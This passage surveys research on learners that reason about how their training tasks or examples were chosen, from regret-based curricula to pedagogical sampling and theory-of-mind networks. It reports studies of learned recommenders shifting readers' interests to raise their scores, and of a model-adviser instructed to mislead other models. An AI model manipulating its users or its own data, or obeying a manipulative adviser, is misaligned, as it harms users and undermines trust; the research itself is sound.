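The student's behaviour also affects how much ice it meets. While it always drives fast, it loses 40 on an icy road where it could have earned 4, so its regret there is 44. Its regret on a dry road is zero, so the teacher picks icy roads. Once the student slows down, its regret is zero on ice and 6 on a dry road, so the teacher switches to dry roads and the student speeds up again. The cycle can settle only when 12% of training roads are icy, because both speeds then earn the same on average. Even then, icy roads are more than twice as common in training as in reality.

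### Training on fictitious roads

One remedy is to let the teacher control everything except the hidden feature and to draw that feature at its real frequency. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. Its drawback is that the student rarely practises on ice. Their own method, SAMPLR, lets the teacher pick icy roads but changes what the student learns from them. At each step, the training program does the following:

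1. It takes the history τ from the road that the teacher chose.
2. It starts from the real frequency of ice and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely ice is on the road ahead, given τ.
3. It puts the car in the same position and at the same speed in a second simulator, and draws a new surface for the road ahead from those probabilities.
4. It applies the student's action there and trains the student on the resulting reward and next state.

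Jiang and colleagues call the result a *fictitious transition*. Suppose the teacher picks an icy road with no frost. The second simulator makes the road icy in only 1.3% of draws, so the student learns that driving fast earns 9.4 on average, however many icy roads the teacher picks.

The teacher's choices still matter because they determine which histories the student practises on. In Jiang and colleagues' racing game, each tile of track has ice with a probability that varies between tracks and averages 1/16 (about 6%). After N tiles, k of them icy, the chance of ice on the next tile is (1 + k)/(16 + N). A student that hits ice on three of the first ten tiles should therefore expect it on about 15% of those ahead. Random sampling rarely produces such starts, but a teacher that favours icy tracks produces them often, and SAMPLR then fills in the rest of the track with a realistic amount of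 ice.

### Fruit and Formula 1 tracks

The first experiment used a game in which the agent kicked through the locked doors of up to eight rooms and then ate either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct 70% of the time and the banana 30%, and a correct apple earned 3 points while a correct banana earned 10. Always choosing the banana is best, averaging 3.0 points against 2.1 for the apple. Agents that trained on random games reached only about 1.0, because they struggled with the rooms. Prioritized replay did worst. It kept switching which fruit was usually correct, much as the teacher in the example keeps switching the amount of ice. Replay with naive grounding kept the apple at 70% while still adjusting the number of rooms, and its agents learned to choose the banana. SAMPLR is the same as naive grounding in this game, because the correct fruit affects nothing before the final reward.

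For the racing game, the researchers trained agents for 5 million steps and tested them on Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks. A full lap earns 1,000 points, minus a small penalty for each step. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random sampling | Prioritized replay | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
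| As in the real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR's agents did as well as those with naive grounding when ice was rare, so extra practice on ice hadn't made them overcautious. At 40% and 60% ice, SAMPLR's agents did clearly better (p < 0.001). No method did well above 60% ice, and at 80% all four scores were far below zero.

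Agents trained with ordinary prioritized replay met less ice than those trained on random tracks, the opposite of the error in the introductory example. Jiang and colleagues think this is because ice-free tracks allow higher scores, and estimated regret grows with the score. It is therefore hard to guess which way a teacher will distort the frequencies, and a student that assumed its teacher exaggerated the danger would have been wrong here.

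### Where the real frequencies come from

SAMPLR needs the true frequency of ice, which the student's training can't provide. When half the training roads are icy, the true frequency might be 50% if the teacher picks fairly, or 5% if it favours ice. In the racing experiment, the researchers chose the true distribution and gave it to the program. They note that it could instead be estimated from samples, but that any error in the estimate would carry over into the policy.

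In robotics, such samples may be all that engineers have. *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept a regret-based teacher relevant by mixing in known real tasks with a fixed probability. In simulation, its wheeled and four-legged robots succeeded 6.8% and 6.1% more often than those trained with the best earlier methods. Correcting a hidden frequency this way could take a large share of real tasks, though. In the example, where 5% of real roads and 50% of the teacher's roads are icy, more than 84% of the practice roads would have to be real before the student drove fast again.

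A teacher can mislead a student without changing how often any hidden condition occurs. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses a box-pushing game in which a hidden variable sets the colour of the box at each step. Pushing the box to its goal earns 10 points when it is yellow and loses 10 when it is blue, which is the case three times in four. Some automatic teachers tried to simplify the game by making the box always yellow. But the hidden variable, which also determines the reward, stayed as it was, so pushing a yellow box now earned 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 on average, and the student learned never to push. In terms of Bayes' rule, over-sampling ice changes the prior, while repainting the box changes the likelihood of the evidence given θ. The paper gives a test for which features a teacher can safely alter, but the test requires a causal diagram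 of the real task, which again has to come from outside.

### What the student would need to know about its teacher

SAMPLR corrects the student's training without giving the student a model of the teacher. It trains the student as if the teacher had picked icy roads as often as they really occur. Jiang and colleagues compare it to a method for cooperative games in which agents train as if their partners had played by a fixed, known rule.

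A student could make the same correction itself with a selection model. In the example, the odds of ice are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 19 on real roads, so the teacher has multiplied them by 19. On a training road without frost, the odds of ice are 1 to 4. Dividing by 19 gives the correct odds for real roads, 1 to 76, or a 1.3% chance of ice. The student needs only the number 19, whether the teacher picks ice to improve the student's driving, to wreck the car or because of a programming error.

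A student that modeled the regret rule could also predict how the training roads will change as its driving changes. This is still a selection model, because the rule can be written as a formula. The goal belongs to the engineers, who can replace the formula. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, give a reason they might. On the most complex of their simulated physics tasks, prioritized replay kept favouring environments that the student rarely solved and was learning little from. A student that knew only the regret rule would expect this to continue. With a designer model, it could expect engineers who want a good driver to notice the waste and perhaps switch to a learnability score, which would drop roads the student never drives successfully. If the engineers said that the car would be sold in Finland instead of Spain, the student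 could also expect more ice, and probably more snow and dark roads.

As with the coin-tossing networks, ordinary training doesn't reward the student for making these predictions. In practice, the teacher tends to model the student instead. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a teacher for language models that keeps an estimate of how much the model would learn from each prompt. An estimate becomes less certain the longer its prompt goes unused, since the model may have changed. The language model doesn't need a matching estimate about the teacher.

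### Learners that influence their own data

A student can affect which tasks it gets without representing the teacher. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. Its main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but training doesn't lead the learner to act on it. A recommender trained only on the accuracy of its current prediction may never learn to drive readers away, even though doing so would raise its later scores.

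They tested this with a game in which an agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating costs the agent half a point immediately but adds a full point to its next reward. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained the agents only on the immediate reward, so they expected the agents to defect, and the agents almost always did.

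The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that happened to cooperate had higher scores at the time of copying, so their settings spread. This happened even when copying took place after every step, probably because an agent that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated a moment ago and to be benefiting from it now.

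Each agent's policy in this game is a single number that sets its chance of defecting, so it cannot represent a teacher, a reader or the game itself. Selection among agents produced behaviour that looks like planning for the future.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news recommender, with readers whose interests and loyalty shift according to what they are shown. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made the readers change faster and more. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their readers more than equally accurate ones trained without it. As a remedy, the researchers tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its actions. This nearly eliminated cooperation in the simple game but didn't work well for the recommender.

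The same thing could happen if engineers trained many drivers, each with its own regret-maximizing teacher, and copied those with the best training scores. A driver that always goes fast would get icy roads and lose 40 points on each, while one that always goes slowly would get dry roads and earn 4. The engineers would copy the slow driver, even though on real roads it averages 4 points and the fast one averages 7.5. They could avoid this by scoring every driver on the same set of roads, with ice at its real frequency.

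## Learners who know the examples were chosen by a teacher

The teacher in the driving simulator chose which roads the student met, which changed the prior. A teacher can also leave the task alone and choose what evidence the learner gets about it, which changes the likelihood. Someone teaching a child the word "dog" will show a poodle and a Great Dane, not two dalmatians. A child who knows the teacher picked the pair to be helpful can conclude more from it than from two dogs that happened to walk past.

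### Three assumptions about examples

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) compares three assumptions a learner can make about how examples were chosen. Under *weak sampling*, the source picks objects without regard to the concept and labels them. If the concept is "cat", the source might point at a desk and say it is not a cat. Under *strong sampling*, the source picks at random from the cats. Under *pedagogical sampling*, the source picks the examples that will best help the learner work out the concept.

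A small example shows how much the assumption matters. There are two objects, *a* and *b*. Concept 1 contains only *a*, and concept 2 contains both. The learner starts out thinking the two concepts are equally likely, and then the source shows it *a* as an example of the correct concept.

Under weak sampling, the source would have picked a half the time whichever concept was true, so the learner's belief in concept 1 stays at 1/2. Under strong sampling, the source would always show a if concept 1 were true, but only half the time if concept 2 were true. Bayes' rule then gives concept 1 a probability of 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3. The learner becomes more confident in concept 1 because the source could have shown b under concept 2 but didn't.

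Even infants seem to distinguish a random draw from a deliberate one. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Denison in which infants watched someone take balls from a bin. If the person wore a blindfold, the infants showed surprise when the balls were of a rare kind. If the person could see into the bin and choose a favourite, the infants showed relatively little surprise. Nobody in this experiment was trying to teach the infants.

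### A teacher and a learner who model each other

For pedagogical sampling, Shafto and colleagues use a pair of equations, in which d is an example and h is a concept:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and α (alpha) sets how strongly. At α = 0, the teacher is equally likely to pick any true example, and as α grows, the teacher increasingly picks the most helpful ones. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's probability of choosing each example as the likelihood. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

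Each equation needs the answer to the other, so the calculation has to start somewhere. They start from random examples and then alternate between the two equations until the answers stop changing. In the small case, starting from strong sampling, the first round goes as follows:

1. A learner that expects random examples gives concept 2 a probability of 1/3 after seeing a, and is certain of it after seeing b.
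2. A teacher of concept 2 who expects this gives a a weight of 1/3 and b a weight of 1, and so shows a one time in four. A teacher of concept 1 can only show a.
3. A learner that expects this teacher gives concept 1 a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5, after seeing a.

In the second round, the teacher's weights are 1/5 and 1, so a teacher of concept 2 shows example *a* with probability 1/6, and the learner's belief in concept 1 after seeing *a* rises to 6/7. In later rounds that probability falls to 1/8 and then 1/10, and the learner's belief approaches certainty.

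This conclusion depends on what else the teacher could have done. Suppose the teacher may also point at b and say that it does not belong. A teacher of either concept then has a better example than a, and shows a with probability 1/3. A learner that sees a still gives each concept probability 1/2, however many rounds it reasons through.

Shafto and colleagues note that people may arrive at these answers without any back-and-forth reasoning. A meta-learner could too. If it trains on many of these tasks with the first-round teacher, concept 1 will be correct in four out of five tasks where it sees example a. It can learn this proportion without representing a teacher, just as the networks learned the coin frequencies. But if someone announced that the teacher may now point out non-members, only a learner that models the teacher's choice would immediately lower its probability for concept 1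 to 1/2.

### The rectangle game

Shafto and colleagues tested the equations with 73 students, using a game about a hidden rectangle on a square board. The teacher marks points, and the computer labels each as inside or outside. If a learner sees two inside points, weak sampling makes every rectangle containing both equally likely, while strong sampling favours smaller ones. A good teacher would mark opposite corners, so a learner who expects a good teacher should draw the tightest rectangle around the points.

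Eighteen students played the teacher first. After adjustment for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corner regions, and 97% of their outside points were in the band closest to the rectangle's edge.

These 18 students and another 26 then played the learner. The experimenters generated the points but told these students that a teacher had chosen them. The remaining 29 students picked their own points and found out whether each was inside the rectangle. When both points were inside, the students who thought a teacher had chosen them drew rectangles with the points near the corners (p < 0.001 in both groups), but the students who had picked their own did not.

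The results were less consistent when one point was inside and the other outside. Students who had already taught tended to put the inside point near a corner, but the 26 who had not taught did the opposite. Being told that a teacher had chosen the points did not always lead people to reason as the equations predict.

### Children who explore less after a lesson

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues ran a similar test with four- and five-year-olds in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*. They built a toy from coloured pipes with four hidden functions: a tube that squeaked, a light, a pad that played notes, and a mirror that reversed the child's face. A toy that only squeaks corresponds to concept 1, and one that does more to concept 2. If a helpful adult who knows the toy shows only the squeak, the child should infer that there is probably nothing else to find.

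The first experiment had 85 children in four groups. The experimenter gave the first group a lesson, saying "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and making it squeak. She gave the second group the same lesson but broke off straight afterwards, saying she had to go and write something down. With the third group, she claimed to have just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. The fourth group saw no squeak. Every child then played with the toy alone.

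| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson | 119 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| A lesson that broke off | 180 | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| An accidental squeak | 133 | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No squeak | 206 | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The second experiment, with 64 children, varied the adult's purpose and audience. Children taught directly found 0.50 other functions on average, those who overheard the experimenter teaching another child found 0.75, and those who overheard her teaching their parent found 1.31. Children who heard her say to herself that she liked making the toy squeak found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues attribute the parent result to teachers fitting lessons to what the pupil knows. A child can assume that another child knows about as much as it does, so a lesson for one suits the other, but an adult may need to hear something different.

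These conditions change the adult's knowledge, options, goal and audience, much as the changed-goal test does. In each case the children's behavior changed in the direction that a model of the adult would predict. Simpler explanations remain possible for some of the results. Children may have learned from experience that "I'm going to show you how my toy works" comes before a full demonstration, though this explanation fits the interrupted lesson less well, because the experimenter used the same words there as in the full one. Bonawitz and colleagues also can't rule out that children paid less attention to a lesson given to their parent, although those children learned about the squeak just as well.

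### What a wrong assumption costs

The children who had a full lesson drew a sensible conclusion, but it was false because the adult had deliberately shown them only one of four functions. The table uses the small case to compare this mistake with the opposite one. It gives the average log loss after one example when the two concepts are equally common. Each row is the source a learner assumes, and each column is the actual source.

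| What the learner assumes | Random members of the concept | Teacher who shows a for concept 2 one time in four | Teacher who always shows b for concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| The one-in-four teacher | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| The teacher who always shows b | infinite | infinite | 0 |

Each learner does best, compared with the others, when its assumption is right. In this example, a learner that is unsure of its source risks less by assuming random examples than by assuming a perfect teacher. A learner that expects random examples still does better with a teacher than without one, and not knowing about the teacher never adds more than 0.20 to its penalty. A learner that expects a perfect teacher becomes certain of concept 1 as soon as it sees a, and its penalty is unlimited if the examples were drawn at random.

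People generalize differently depending on whether they believe a teacher chose the examples, even when that belief is false. In an experiment by Shafto and colleagues, 84 people each saw three lines from a category of lines of similar length and then judged which other lines belonged. Earlier participants had picked some of the sets to teach the category, and the experimenters had drawn the others at random. The experimenters told half of the people the truth about how their lines were chosen and told the other half the opposite. People who believed a teacher had chosen their lines accepted a narrower range of lines (p < 0.005). The range was narrowest for people who had random lines but thought a teacher had chosen them, and widest for people who had a teacher's lines but thought they were random.

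*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) found that a learner can benefit from teaching without knowing that it is being taught. People crossed a grid in which some colours of tile would lose them points. Those who were just playing took the shortest safe route. Those who were showing a partner which colours were safe made detours across safe tiles and sometimes walked in loops. The researchers ran a standard algorithm for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what someone values from how they act. The algorithm assumes that the person is only doing the task, yet it learned the values of the tiles better from people who were showing.

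A learner can infer much more from examples if it models the teacher correctly. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked 39 people to teach four text patterns by writing strings that did or did not fit. For "exactly five digits", a person might give 12345 as a match and then 1234A as a near miss. The researchers gave these examples to two Bayesian programs, one that assumed the strings were random and one that assumed a helpful teacher chose them. The second program did at least as well as the first across the settings they tried, and in one setting it gave the right pattern a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the first. The human teachers mislabelled 6.6% of their strings, and Ouyang and Frank suspect that such errors do more harm to a learner that assumes its teacher is helpful.

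### What the learner has to be given

All of these inferences require a list of possible concepts as well as the examples. If the small case had a third concept that contained a, b and a further object c, the same single round of reasoning would give concept 1 a probability of 70% instead of 80%. With real concepts, the list quickly becomes too long. A program that models a teacher must consider every set of examples the teacher might have given, and for each one run the simpler learner that the teacher has in mind. Ouyang and Frank made this manageable by allowing only three candidate patterns for each lesson and using the strings people had written as the teacher's options.

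The learner also needs to know the teacher's aim. Suppose the source wants the learner to guess wrong but may only show true members. In the equations, this means setting α to −1, which reverses the teacher's preferences. For concept 2, the source now shows a in three cases out of four, and a learner that knows this gives concept 1 a probability of only 4/7, or 57%, after seeing a. The teachers that maximise regret in the driving example have a different aim, which is to find what the student does badly.

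Finally, the learner needs to know what the teacher believes about the learner. If a teacher of concept 2 wrongly thinks that the learner has already seen b, then a and b look equally useful, and the teacher shows a half the time. A learner that knows about this mistake should go back to 2/3. The teacher's beliefs about the learner also affect how well it teaches. Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built teaching programs that watched a learner in a simple grid to infer its goal and how far it could see, then chose a demonstration for it in a harder grid. Learners did better with these teachers than with ones that treated all learners alike, and the advantage grew as the teacher's estimates of the learner became more accurate.

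Teacher and learner must also agree on a starting point, because the paired equations generally have many solutions. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (2017), Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch trained a teacher network and a student network together on the rectangle game. The student could guess the rectangle from two points, but the points had no visible relation to it because the networks had settled on an arbitrary code. When the researchers instead trained the student on random points, and then trained the teacher to suit that fixed student, the teacher picked points close to opposite corners, as people do.

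A programmer can also give a learner a ready-made conclusion about the teacher's choices, instead of what it would need to reason its way there. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) describes a tutor program that shows a learner which coloured balls to pick to reach a goal. The learner knows that purple balls are the most common. If the tutor picks purple less often than expected five times in a row, a built-in rule makes the learner treat purple as irrelevant to the goal. Learners with this rule did best, provided that the tutor was really trying to teach. But the rule is only a selection model, so being told that the tutor's reasons had changed could not alter the learner's behaviour.

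### Language models and the motives behind advice

Large language models can describe a teacher's or a salesman's aims without such a rule. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also take a source's incentives into account when someone gives them information. According to a later summary in *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), the models could discount a source about as well as an ideal reasoner in controlled settings, but did worse with realistic material such as online advertisements.

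Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested teaching more directly in *Beyond Skepticism*. They gave models a translation tip and said that a teacher had either offered it on purpose or revealed it by accident. The models' confidence moved less after the deliberate tip, the opposite of what the paired equations predict for a trusted teacher. In some trials teacher and student were rivals, which could explain some distrust. The test deserves little weight because it used old models such as GPT-4o, and the paper has broken citations and many references to unrelated work.

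Robinson and colleagues tested six models released by mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best offer in an online marketplace without falling for a scam, and picking the one code change that really fixed a security hole. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent advice at every step, with instructions to help in some runs and to mislead in others. The researchers hid this motive from the model doing the task, telling it only that the suggestions came from an outside adviser.

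Without advice, the models solved about 71% of tasks on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and harmful advice cut it to about 31%. There were only 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough, but all six models did worse with harmful advice.

The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the harmful adviser's recommended actions −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trust advisers too readily. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may have taught models to go along with what others say, but they did not test this.

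They tried two remedies: a warning that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and a *vigilance harness*. The harness is a program around the model that prompts it, in separate conversations, for the action it would take without advice and for a rating of the advised action. It raises or lowers a trust score for the adviser based on these ratings, and follows the advice only if the score exceeds the model's own success rate on that kind of task.

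| Average share of tasks solved | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, models did about as well on average as they did with no adviser, whichever kind of advice they received. This suggests that the harness loses much of the benefit of good advice, although Robinson and colleagues describe it as largely keeping that benefit. The formula for trust explains the result. Trust starts at 0.5, and one piece of advice with a positive rating v raises it to 0.5 + v²/4, which is 0.57 for a typical helpful rating of 0.54. If a model solves 70% of tasks alone, the rating would have to be about 0.9 before the harness let the advice overrule the model's choice, and the model makes only one choice in the marketplace and code tasks.

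The trust score also gives little information about an adviser's purpose. It measures how good the adviser's suggestions have been, so it would treat an honest but incompetent adviser and a clever, dishonest one alike if their advice were equally bad. But the model should predict their next advice differently, because a dishonest adviser who learns that the model checks prices will start to lie about something else. The warning does mention motive, but not which one the adviser has, and the models became more suspicious of helpful advisers as well as harmful ones. On the code tasks, the warning barely changed how often harmful advice misled them.

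## Telling an agent from a mechanism in a grid world

The learners in the teaching experiments had good reason to think that a person had chosen their examples, but a system that receives a series of tasks must judge from the tasks alone whether a goal explains them well. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the same judgement for moving objects, asking whether an object's movement is better explained by a goal or by a mechanism that simply reacts.

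### Dennett's stances

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes systems whose behaviour people can sometimes predict by assuming that they have beliefs and desires. An observer who takes this approach, which Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts from what the system is made of and the laws of nature. Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system if assuming that it is rational helps to predict it, whether or not it really has beliefs.

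Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Physics explains a falling stone more simply than a goal does, because someone who thinks the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanism "heat if the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally short. A program that plays the board game go is much simpler to describe by its goal, "it wants to win", than by the mechanism of its neural network, which would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

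*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) ties the intentional stance to brevity more generally. One of its examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some groups of cells move across the grid like objects, and an observer who tracks the objects can predict the grid with much less information than one who records every cell. Dennett argues that beliefs and desires are real patterns in the same sense.

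He also describes a *design stance*, which predicts what a thing will do from its design, often without examining its internals. People who take this stance sometimes think about a designer and sometimes only about a function. You can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without thinking about the clockmaker, who matters mainly if the design might change. Orseau and colleagues compare only the other two stances.

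### Devices and agents among four balloons

Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* if an observer describes it by how it responds to its inputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by what it is trying to achieve. Their test uses a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A yellow triangle moves up, down, left or right, and the observer must decide from its path which description is better.

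Each device description is a table that lists a move for every situation. A situation consists of the triangle's last move and what is in the next cell in that direction (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons). That makes 24 situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. The agent descriptions are goals, one for each balloon. An agent knows the map and takes a best move towards its balloon, except for occasional mistakes.

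The observer doesn't know which table or goal is right, so it averages over all of them. The result is a *mixture* of devices and a mixture of agents, each of which gives a probability to any path. If the observer starts out thinking that devices and agents are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agents) / (P(path | agents) + P(path | devices))

A straight ten-step walk to a balloon shows how this works, assuming that all ten steps happen in the same situation and each has only one best move.

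1. The agent mixture gives the magenta balloon, say, a prior of 1/4. It starts with no idea how often the agent makes mistakes, so after n good moves it gives another good move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same rule as for a coin with an unknown bias. Over ten steps this is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × 10/11 = 1/11. The path therefore has a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. It would be higher if another balloon lay in the same direction.
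2. The device mixture starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. After n identical moves in the same situation, it gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4). Over ten steps this is 1/4 × 2/5 × ... × 10/13 = 6/1716, or 1/286.

The walk is therefore at least 6.5 times as probable under the agent mixture, which raises the probability of an agent from 50% to at least 87%.

This figure depends on how the two mixtures handle mistakes. The agent mixture has one unknown error rate, while the device mixture allows any probabilities for the four moves, including nearly random ones. If each device instead had one intended move per situation and the same kind of error rate as the agents, the device mixture would also give the walk a probability of about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, and the walk would be no evidence for either mixture over the other.

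A turn is better evidence. Suppose that after ten steps to the right, the triangle turns upward through a gap that leads to the balloon, although the cell to its right is still empty. A device should go right again because its situation hasn't changed, so the device mixture gives the turn a probability of only 1/14. An agent heading for the balloon should turn, and the agent mixture gives this a probability of 11/12. This one move favours the agent by almost 13 to 1, and the ratio would be even higher with the alternative treatment of mistakes.

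### Which paths looked like agents

The table gives the log loss of each mixture on the six paths that Orseau and colleagues tested. Lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means odds of about 10 to 1.

| Path | Devices | Agents | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
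| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counted as agent-like because the balloon was hard to reach, and a device would have needed many coincidences to get there. The rule "turn right at a wall" explains everything the wall-follower does, although an observer might be tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls.

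For the random path, the 12 to 1 odds only compare two poor explanations, because the test allows no others. An observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would have a log loss of 138.6, better than either mixture.

The judgment about the path with two balloons depends even more on what the observer considers possible. The agent mixture for this path let the triangle change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. With goals that never change, the mixture's log loss was 92.1, and the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. A learner that assumes a task designer has one permanent aim could likewise mistake a designer who changes their mind for a mechanism.

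The experimenters designed all six of the triangle's paths. They made it run in circles, presumably to see whether the test would call it a device. The test correctly identified which description fits the path better, but it couldn't detect the purpose behind the path. Similarly, a series of tasks can look mechanical even though someone chose each one for a reason.

### What a designer hypothesis costs

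Measuring explanations of a series of tasks in *bits* makes them easier to compare. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing among 16 such options takes four bits. The length of an explanation is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, plus the number needed to specify the details of the tasks that the hypothesis doesn't determine. Each bit by which one explanation is shorter than another doubles the odds in its favor, so the 6.5 to 1 odds for the straight walk amount to a difference of 2.7 bits.

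In the grid world, naming a balloon takes only 2 bits, while writing out a complete table takes 48. But the agent mixture's 2 bits don't count the map, which the observer already has, or the best route to every balloon, which the observer works out in advance. Orseau and colleagues recognise this problem for a version of the test that penalises devices for computing time, and suggest that the observer could compensate by doubling the penalty for each goal.

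To explain its tasks as the work of a designer, a learner needs a set of possible goals, a planner that works out what someone with each goal would do, and a model of the designer's situation, including what the designer knows and can do. It then no longer has to list the tasks.

Suppose a builder has 16 kinds of maze and picks one for each of 40 circumstances, such as "the learner has just failed twice on the left". The following figures are invented.

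- A table of the builder's choices takes 4 bits per circumstance.
- A fixed rule, such as "pick one of the learner's two weakest kinds", takes 60 bits to write. It leaves two options each time, so it needs another bit per circumstance.
- A designer model needs 3 bits to pick one of eight goals and 5 bits to pick one of 32 possible situations for the builder. It also leaves two options each time.
- Writing a planner from scratch takes 2,000 bits, about 250 characters of computer code. A learner that already has the concept of a person with aims can use that instead, and needs only 10 bits to pick it out from about a thousand concepts.

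| Explanation | Stating it | Filling in the 40 choices | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of choices | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Fixed rule | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Designer, with the planner written from scratch | 2,008 | 40 | 2,048 |
| Designer, for a learner that has the concept of a person | 18 | 40 | 58 |

For the narrow learner, which has to write its own planner, the designer model is by far the longest explanation. It becomes shorter than the table only after about 670 circumstances, and it never becomes shorter than the fixed rule while the builder's aim stays the same. Each change of aim adds 60 bits to the fixed rule and only 3 to the designer model, but the builder would still need to have had 36 different aims before the designer model was shorter. For the learner that has the concept of a person, the designer model is shorter than the table from the seventh circumstance and shorter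 than the fixed rule from the start.

When a fixed 80% of maze exits are on the left, modeling a designer doesn't improve the predictions, so it would never be worthwhile for either learner.

It is also harder to distinguish a device from an agent if the observer counts any computer program as a device, since a program can contain a planner and a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of an interpreter for agents. A program that works out what someone with a given goal would choose is a designer model, whether the observer calls it a device or an agent.

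The comparison applies only loosely to neural networks, which don't write out hypotheses or count bits. For a network, the difficulty with a planner is mostly the amount of training needed to learn one.

### How much exposure to agents a network needed

In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network, ToMnet, to predict agents' behaviour without giving it a planner or the idea of a goal. The name comes from *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for the ability to represent what others want and believe. Its input is an agent's movement through mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. One part of the network summarises the agent's behaviour in past mazes, another summarises its behaviour so far in the current maze, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next.

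The simplest agents ignored their surroundings and had fixed probabilities for going up, down, left or right or staying put. The researchers grouped them into "species". In one, nearly every agent had a favourite move that it almost always made, while agents in another were much more erratic. If an agent goes left once, the probability under Bayes' rule that it will go left next time is about 96% for the predictable species and 25% for the erratic one. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each species, using 640,000 training examples. Each network's predictions came close to the Bayesian ones and were best for the species it had trained on.

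This is the same result as for the coin-tossing networks, with agents in place of coins. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe the network's weights as a prior over agents and its summary of one agent as a posterior. ToMnet can therefore be a distribution model of agents.

ToMnet needed far more training to model agents with goals. In the next experiments, each agent preferred one of four objects, and ToMnet trained on 32 million examples. After that, seeing a new agent in one maze was enough for ToMnet to predict which object the agent would go for in another. Some agents were penalized so heavily for moving that they usually took the nearest object, and ToMnet could tell from one path whether an agent had gone out of its way. The researchers regard this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

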